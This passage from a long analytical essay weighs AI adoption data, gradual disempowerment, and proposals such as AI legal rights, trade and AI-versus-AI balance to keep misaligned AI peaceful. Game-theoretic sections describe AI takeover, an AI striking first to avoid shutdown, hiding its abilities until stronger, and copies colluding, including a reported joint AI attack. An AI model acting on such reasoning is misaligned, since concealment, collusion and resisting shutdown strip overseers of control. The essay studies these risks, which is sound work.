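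These findings are compatible with slow national adoption if factories gained soon after they got cheap electricity but many waited years for it. If that wait caused most of the delay, AI should spread much faster than electricity did, because a factory in 1900 might have had no power station within reach, whereas a firm today can use a new AI model over the internet on the day of its release. If factories mainly needed time to reorganise, AI may be nearly as slow. Damron's results also suggest that early adopters can pull ahead of their competitors, which would put pressure on the rest to follow.

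### What the adoption figures count

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The bureau then widened the question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function, so a bakery that uses a chatbot only to write advertisements now counts. Under the new wording, the share started at about 18% and had reached about 22% by July 2026.

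About eight of the twelve extra percentage points came from the change of wording, so joining the two series would wrongly suggest that adoption had more than doubled in less than a year. Within each series, adoption rose by roughly three percentage points a year on the old question and about six on the new one, but proportional growth slowed from about 60% a year to about 35%. Neither comparison is quite fair, since the new question includes uses that the old one left out.

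Both questions also fail to distinguish a firm where one person occasionally asks a chatbot for help from one that has automated its accounts. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, gives a little more detail. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax was flat at 37%. Large companies are clearly trying to use AI for more than conversation, but the survey gives little sign that more of them are profiting from it.

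Adoption can also be measured by hours of use. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project objects that time is a poor guide to importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. An official could likewise settle a country's tariff rates in one conversation with a chatbot. Several media outlets suspected that this had happened with the American tariffs of April 2025, but the government denied it. The objection is a good one for questions of power, because a few people make most of the decisions that matter.

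### The fastest adopters

The AI Futures Project also argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, while Narayanan and Kapoor look mainly at the most cautious. A hospital that wants a sepsis predictor has to hold meetings, pay a supplier and train its staff, but a doctor can just open ChatGPT. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It also cites a survey in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year, and another in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week.

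Narayanan and Kapoor reply on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that many of these uses are mundane. A majority of doctors in an American Medical Association survey reported using AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. As with the Census figures, much of the disagreement comes from surveys counting different things.

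AI 2027 argues, however, that most doctors and lawyers could ignore AI without affecting the outcome. In its view, the groups that matter most are the AI companies themselves, politicians and their staff, and the military. AI companies already know how to use a new model, and hardly any regulation stops them from using it in-house the day it is ready. If that model then set off an intelligence explosion, the companies could have a superintelligence before the rest of the economy had finished adopting its predecessors. AI 2027 suggests that the superintelligence could also help get around slow adopters, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

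The claim about first customers is well supported, since AI companies already rely heavily on their own models for programming. The claim about bypassing everyone else assumes that a company can build a superintelligence mostly in-house. Narayanan and Kapoor deny this because they think an AI would need experience from the outside world to become so capable. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some with only ten or twenty hours at the wheel, so the two decades that self-driving cars took may reflect how inefficiently today's AI learns. This is reasonable, although a teenager has also spent over a decade moving around in the world before the first lesson.

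The slow-adoption argument is weaker for the military. In 2025, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, more than a year earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. The contracts do not show that soldiers are using AI for anything important. But armed forces have a strong reason to adopt it before their rivals do, and the public may not find out until later.

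### What both camps accept

In November 2025, the two camps published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of a workshop that July, where some of them looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. They use "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for AI that can do virtually everything humans can, just as well but faster and more cheaply, and describe such systems as "humans in the cloud".

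Until strong AGI exists, both camps expect AI to behave like a normal technology. When it automates one part of a job, people will move to the parts it cannot do, and those parts will limit how much faster the whole job gets. Both also accept that if strong AGI arrived within the next decade, it would not be a normal technology, because it would be better than people at moving on to the remaining tasks.

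They thought AI might match or beat expert humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly including ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. But none of them would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. The benchmark prediction has held up well so far. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported a best score below 1% in March 2026 and 62.7% on its standard setup that September. Over roughly the same period, the share of American firms using AI rose by only a few percentage points.

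The camps also agree on much of what to do. They consider alignment unsolved and think nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control over nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They want AI companies to be open about their safety measures and governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion. They also think wider use of AI in the economy is generally good, partly because people learn about its weaknesses by using it.

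Narayanan and Kapoor say fairly clearly that if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the decade, their view has failed or is no longer useful. They had already conceded in their newsletter that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

The *AI 2027* camp gives no comparable condition in the joint essay, though it has changed its forecasts. When *AI 2027* was published in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen gave median dates for strong AGI of 2028, 2031 and 2031. By the time of the joint essay, these had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033. Their theory does imply a test. If AI took over nearly all AI research and its capabilities then grew no faster than before, they would be wrong about the step on which most of their scenario depends. The two camps said they were working together on measures that would distinguish between their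 predictions early enough to be useful.

Second Thoughts reduces the slow view to the prediction that there is no fast path to AI general and intelligent enough to behave differently from past technologies, and the choice to keep people supervising it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to encourage supervision, because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be good business. But this reason weakens as AI improves, and competition may then push companies to drop supervision, as it might push them to drop code review.

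### Losing power without a contest

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that such decisions could lead people to lose control of their future, as firms and governments replace them with AI one job at a time. In its account, this could happen without an AI that seeks power or people who try to stop it, both of which feature in most accounts of AI takeover.

Their argument starts from why institutions serve people. Laws, elections and consumer choice are part of the answer, but institutions also need people to function. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, individual income and payroll taxes provide more than four-fifths of federal revenue, so a government that ruined its workers would soon run out of money. Even a dictator needs people to carry out orders. During the Moscow coup of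 August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

If AI could do all this work more cheaply, people would have much less to withhold. They might still vote, but the government would no longer depend on their labour or their willingness to fight. The effects could reinforce each other. Companies with few employees might lobby for rules that favour more automation, and a state that got most of its revenue from them would have a reason to agree. If AI also produced most of the news and entertainment, it would influence what people thought about the change.

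Kulveit and colleagues do not think making each AI obey its owner would solve this. Every manager might get exactly what they asked for while competition between firms moved the economy in a direction nobody had chosen. People would end up in much the same position as Hume's weaker species, although nobody had defeated them.

The closest existing parallel is probably a country that gets its revenue from oil instead of from its people's work. In 2001, Michael Ross found that countries relying heavily on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But in 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for growing oil wealth to make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered its large oil fields, and it has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a state depends less on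 its people's work, although Norway still needs Norwegians to run its ministries, police and army.

### Would people really lose control this way?

One reason for doubt is that people would still have work to withhold until AI had replaced nearly all of it. Predictions of this kind have been wrong before. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Narayanan points to projections that radiology will grow for decades, even though nobody has identified a particular ability that AI lacks and the job requires. He and Kapoor expect many people to have jobs specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control. As long as institutions need this work, the people who do it have bargaining power.

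A deeper objection is that people might keep power without working. They could own the AI systems, or shares in the companies that do, and live on the income. If the systems did what their owners wanted, each person might also have an AI that read every proposed law and explained how it would affect them. Ordinary voters could then be better represented than they are now. Pensioners already do well politically without working, since they vote in large numbers and governments spend a great deal on them.

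This objection is strong if everyone has a share in the AI systems and the law protects it. But many people own hardly any assets today, and they would have to get a share while they still had bargaining power. Property and voting rights are also only as secure as the institutions that enforce them. Pensioners can rely on the courts and police partly because people work there, many of them with elderly parents. It is less clear who would enforce the rights of a whole population that the state no longer needed.

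Because the change is gradual, people might also have time to notice it and stop it. A government can require human workers or human approval even if every firm in the country would rather automate, but it may hesitate to impose costs that rival countries avoid. Reversing course also becomes harder once the people who knew how to do a job have retired. For example, a tax office that has dismissed most of its inspectors may need years to train new ones.

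Adoption surveys suggest that AI is still a long way from replacing nearly all human labour. But a government could stop depending on its citizens' consent much earlier, without automating the whole economy. With an automated army and police force that obeyed its orders, it would no longer face the kind of refusal that ended the Moscow coup, and a few large companies could provide its revenue. This change would barely show up in national averages of AI adoption. Keeping human soldiers and police officers, with the right to refuse unlawful orders, would therefore protect more of the public's power than slowing the use of AI in ordinary offices.

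## Legal rights, trade and rival AIs: can unequal powers keep the peace?

If people could no longer defeat AI, and firms and armies no longer needed human labor, people would want AI to have some other reason to leave them alone. One proposal is to give AI systems legal rights, so that they could gain more by trading with people than by fighting them. Another is to have many AI systems restrain one another, as rival companies do. Both are meant to keep the peace without first solving alignment, so they matter most if AI systems turn out to have goals that nobody wanted.

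### Why each side might strike first

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that current law pushes people and advanced AI towards war. They consider AI systems that have roughly human abilities, have goals that conflict with people's, and can anticipate what others will do. The law treats such a system as its owner's property. A company whose AI shares 40 percent of its goals would rather replace it with one that shares 80 percent, and the AI cannot achieve its own goals once it is switched off. If the AI resists, the government will side with the company. The AI therefore has a reason to disempower everyone who might help its owner.

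In their model, each side can either attack the other or ignore it:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000, although each would have got 3,000 if both had stayed peaceful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the AI does not help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

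Salib and Goldstein invented the payoffs in their model, and the result depends on a surprise attack being worth more than peace. For today's AI systems, an attack is surely worth less than peace, since they need people to run their data centres. Salib and Goldstein accept this and call such systems low-power. They apply their model to moderate-power systems, which have some chance of escaping human control but would risk a great deal in a war.

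Salib and Goldstein find that making it illegal to delete such an AI would keep it peaceful only with some payoffs. The AI must get more than 1,000 from obeying, or it will rebel, and humans must keep more than 3,000, or they would do better to leave the AI alone. Both can get enough if there is 5,000 to divide, but not if there is only 3,999. Humans would also lose something every year under the ban, so the AI would have good reason to expect them to repeal it.

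### Making trade worth more than war

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI could then trade a vaccine for computing power to use for its own goals. A contract in which both sides promised not to attack would be useless, because after a war there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts can enforce a series of contracts, each for a single vaccine.

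In the model, each trade brings each side 3, while a successful surprise attack brings 5,000 and ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than an attack would bring, so both do better to keep trading. Unlike a ban on deletion, trade benefits humans too, so they have a reason to leave the AI's rights in place.

However, the model makes peace look easier than it is. Salib and Goldstein say that if the parties cared less about the future, they would simply need more trades, but this is true only up to a point. If each trade counted for 0.1 percent less than the one before, perhaps because the arrangement might collapse, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000, and an attack would be worth more.

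The model also gives the winner of a war a single payoff and then ends. In reality, a victorious AI could go on using the factories and power stations that survived. To decide whether to attack, it would have to compare trading with people to having all those resources without people's help. That comparison depends on how much the help is worth, and the figure of 3 is based on an assumed value for it.

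Even if trade is worth more than war, both sides have to trust each other. Suppose the whole series of trades is worth 6,000 to each side. A side that thinks the other is more likely than not to attack should still attack first. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help by showing that humans intended to cooperate, and a long record of honoured contracts would help more.

They cite evidence that trade has reduced violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict, and in an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But these people had similar abilities and continued to need one another, so this is weak evidence of how a much stronger party would act if it might stop needing the weaker one.

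### How the terms change as the gap widens

Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy 20 percent of all resources, with each side equally likely to win. Each side could expect 40 percent from fighting, so any peaceful division that gave both sides more than 40 percent would suit them better. We can use the same method for a stronger AI:

| AI's chance of winning | Resources that war destroys | Humans' expected share from war | Most that humans could get in peace |
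|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 8% | 28% |
| 99% | 20% | 1% | 21% |
| 99% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

As the AI gets stronger, peace remains possible, but humans have to accept a smaller share. They lose most of their remaining bargaining power when the AI can fight a war without losing much. In the third row, humans would almost certainly lose a war but might still get a fifth of everything, because the AI would rather give that up than fight for it. In the fourth, a war poses no threat to the AI, so it gives up almost nothing.

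People might therefore protect themselves better by making a war harmful to an AI than by trying to win it. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked. This would hurt the AI much more than people, who can get by with ordinary computers. Russia's nuclear weapons protect it from a stronger United States in much the same way. But an AI might disable the system first, and an accident or a terrorist might set it off in peacetime.

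Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would make no difference to a high-power AI, meaning one that could defeat humanity with almost no losses and needed nothing from people. They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to qualify, because it would also have to do without human labour.

### What comparative advantage does and doesn't protect

An AI could be better than people at everything and still gain from hiring them. Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 100 units of research or do 20 server repairs, while a person can produce 1 unit of research or do 2 repairs. In the time each takes to do one repair, the AI could produce 5 units of research, but the person could produce only half a unit. If the AI gives the person 2 units of research for each repair, it gains 3 units each time, and the person gets 4 units an hour instead of 1.

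Economists say the person has a comparative advantage in repairs, meaning they give up less than the AI does to do one. This advantage does not disappear as the AI improves. If the AI became ten times better at research and no better at repairs, it would be willing to pay ten times as much for each repair.

But comparative advantage shows only that an AI does better by trading with people than by ignoring them, not that it does better by trading than by taking what they have. In the example, an hour of human work is worth at most 10 units of research to the AI. If the land and energy that keep the person alive for each hour of work could instead run chips that produced 30 units, the AI would gain more by taking those resources than it could lose by giving up the person's work.

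American horses and mules had a similar problem. Their number fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still do some jobs, but most horses' work was no longer worth the cost of their feed and pasture.

Unlike horses, people own land. If the AI respected their property, landowners could charge it nearly 30 units and live very well without working. People without land would be in trouble, because wages of at most 10 could not pay for resources that cost 30. Property rights, rather than labour, would then protect people. This is a problem for the whole proposal, which expected the AI to respect people's property because it needed their labour.

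Salib and Goldstein recognise that trade could fail in this way, and they think whether it does depends on what the AI is short of. If it is short of energy, it will want the energy that people use, and people might "starve in the dark". If it is short of chips, it can trade energy to people, because people don't need advanced chips to live. They add that a very capable AI might build fusion reactors and stop being short of energy.

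Their own example, an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible, makes this less reassuring. Because there are infinitely many primes, the AI always has something better to do than repair servers, so it always gains from hiring people. But an AI that can always use more computing can also always use more of the energy and land that computing requires. An AI with modest goals would be much safer to live beside, but it would also have less reason to hire anyone.

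### Why a growing gap is more dangerous

Even if both sides would gain from peace, they may be unable to agree on it while one is getting stronger. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), Fearon asked why rational states fight when war destroys things they could have divided. One of his answers was the commitment problem. A state that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise not to use that strength, so its rival may attack while it still can.

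Suppose that humans and an AI compete for a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. A fight costs each side 0.1, and the winner keeps the prize from then on. The AI has a 0.3 chance of winning now and a 0.9 chance later. If humans fight now, they have a 0.7 chance of winning both prizes, so they can expect:

0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3

If humans keep the peace, the AI might let them have the entire first prize. In the second period, however, the AI could expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a fight, so it would insist on at least that much and leave humans at most 0.2. The most that humans can get from peace is therefore:

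1 + 0.2 = 1.2

Humans do better by fighting now, although a deal could leave both sides better off than a fight. If humans got 1.4 and the AI got 0.6, for example, the AI would also have more than the 0.5 it expects from fighting now. It would promise to accept these terms, but in the second period it could demand 0.8, and humans know this.

A stable gap would not cause this fight, even if it were large. If the AI's chance of winning stayed at 0.3, both sides would prefer peace to war as long as humans got between 1.3 and 1.5. If it stayed at 0.9, the range would be 0.1 to 0.3, a terrible deal for humans but still better than fighting. If the AI's chance is rising, humans should attack, with these costs, only if they expect it to exceed 0.8 later.

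Salib and Goldstein argue that trade avoids this trap because it makes both sides richer. Trade can do this if humans get enough of the gains. If trade added 0.2 to the second prize and war would end that trade, humans might get up to 1.4 from peace. But an AI that was nearly certain to win a war would be in a strong position to keep the extra 0.2, and if it did, humans would still prefer to fight now.

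For humans, fighting now might just mean shutting down the computers, which could well be the right response to a dangerous AI. But an AI that expected this would have a reason to hide its abilities until it was stronger.

### Goldstein on war between humans and AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) applies Fearon's theory to such a conflict in more detail and finds two further reasons why peace might fail. The first is that the two sides might disagree about who would win. If each thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning a prize of 1, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever won, both will demand at least 0.6 and no division can satisfy both. Such disagreements are likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought a war of this kind.

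The other reason is that people and AI might not find obvious limits to a war. Human enemies have sometimes spared each other's cities or stopped at a river, because each side could see that the other had something similar to lose. An AI may have no civilians or territory, so even if both sides wanted to fight a limited war, they might not agree on its limits.

Goldstein recommends measuring AI capabilities better and capping how fast they grow. Both ideas follow from the theory, and a cap would address the commitment problem directly. He also suggests giving AI systems territory or letting them take part in democratic politics, perhaps as citizens, but these ideas are riskier. Territory would give an AI something to lose, but also a place to build its own power stations and chip factories. If an AI could vote, its copies could soon outnumber human voters.

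AI systems may also be able to solve part of the commitment problem in a way that governments cannot. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* mentions tools for examining an AI's internal workings, which might let others check whether it intends to keep a promise. But current tools are not good enough for this, and the promise would also have to bind any successor the AI helped to build.

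Goldstein's theory does not cover extreme capability gaps. People do not negotiate with ants before stepping on an anthill, because the ants cannot do enough harm to deter them. In the forum discussion of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, a reader commented that figuring out how to negotiate with humans looks like a small part of the ants' survival problem.

### Rights and the off-switch

Giving AI systems rights could also remove the means of restraining them. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI should own its trained parameters and the computers it needs, and that nobody should be able to take these away, just as nobody may take a person's organs. This would reassure the AI, but people would give up their strongest form of control over it while it still depended on them.

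*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers the worry that rights would make it illegal to shut down a dangerous AI. It points out that human rights often conflict and that courts have ways to resolve this. An AI may act much faster than a court, but people could switch it off before the hearing, just as police can arrest a suspect before a trial. Switching off an AI by mistake would do less harm than wrongly executing a person, because people could switch the AI back on.

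Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to AIs' legal rights. An AI could lose money or business opportunities if it bought weapons or improved itself without human oversight, and it would have no general right to privacy or to copy itself. These limits would keep the capability gap from growing quickly, so they may do as much for peace as the rights. But they work only while people can detect violations and collect the fines.

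### Restraining AI with other AIs

Other writers would rather use many AI systems to rebuild a balance of power. The science-fiction writer David Brin argued in *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023) that AIs should be separate individuals with registered identities and reasons to report one another's misconduct. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that it matters more for robots to obey the law than to share our values. He thought robots would hesitate to rob people if they relied on the same laws to protect their own property from one another, because robbing people might undermine those laws.

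The engineer Eric Drexler prefers to avoid creating a single powerful agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a collection of services that perform particular tasks. One system might design a bridge while several others check it for faults. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for completely selfish AIs. He thinks people can readily prevent collusion among systems that only answer questions. For example, they could use many systems with different training, prevent them from communicating, and reward any system that exposes a false answer.

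This could make collusion much harder. If each of 20 checkers has a 90 percent chance of keeping quiet about a fault, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. If they are copies of one model that always decide alike, the chance is 90 percent, the same as for a single checker.

Drexler's method removes opportunities for AIs to build trust with each other, so it is more convincing for checking a design than for restraining AIs that run companies or armies. Those AIs have to communicate and remember past events, which would give them such opportunities.

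### Corporations as a precedent

Corporations are the best existing example of powerful artificial bodies governed by law. A large company has more money, information and specialists than any individual, and it may pursue little except profit. Salib and Goldstein point out that it already has the rights they propose for AI. It can make contracts, own property and sue, and it can lose money if it breaks the law.

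No company has taken over a modern democracy by force, largely because others keep each company in check. Competitors take its customers, workers go on strike, and governments can break it up, as the American courts did with Standard Oil in 1911. Competition authorities also use Drexler's idea of rewarding the first to tell. The first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess can often avoid punishment, so each member has to worry that another will confess first.

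This is good evidence that entities much more capable than an individual can live under common rules. But companies consist of people, who can refuse orders or report crimes, and they act slowly enough for courts to keep up. Governments with far more force also restrain them. If AIs ran the companies, the courts and the police, all these checks would depend on how the AIs behaved.

The East India Company shows what can happen when a company has its own army. In the early nineteenth century it had around 200,000 soldiers and ruled much of India. The British Parliament could still control it, and regulated it before taking over its territories in 1858. But Parliament mainly protected British interests, and the company's Indian subjects had no vote on these decisions.

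### Collusion, copies and bystanders

After the joint attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, people cannot assume that separately run AIs will compete. Copies of an AI are also harder to turn against each other than companies are. A cartel breaks down because each member wants more profit for itself, but if two copies want the same outcome, neither gains by betraying the other, even when offered a reward for confessing. Salib and Goldstein suggest that millions of coordinated copies with identical goals would be best described as a single decision-maker. They also think the first AI of this kind might attract so much investment that rivals never appear. A balance of power would therefore need AIs with different goals, probably from different developers, with none far ahead of the rest.

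AIs that did compete might still harm people. *Book Review* (2019), a review of *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes Drexler's concern that AI services will be better at objective tasks, such as maximising a company's profit, than at vague ones, such as giving customers something of real value. Companies could then gain more from AI than ordinary people do, even if every system obeyed its user. Fierce competition might also make AI companies less willing to spend money on protections for people that do not help the companies win.

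People have often upheld the law among themselves while denying it to others, which is a reason to doubt Hanson's hope that AIs would protect people's property to preserve their own laws. In 1832, the US Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land. Georgia gave the land to its own citizens by lottery anyway, and in 1838 federal troops forced most of the Cherokee to leave. Property law among white Americans did not collapse as a result. The officials and soldiers who might have enforced the ruling answered to other white Americans, much as AI police might answer to other AIs. A balance among AIs would protect people only if some of the AIs were willing to defend them, and people would have to solve enough of the alignment problem to build those AIs.
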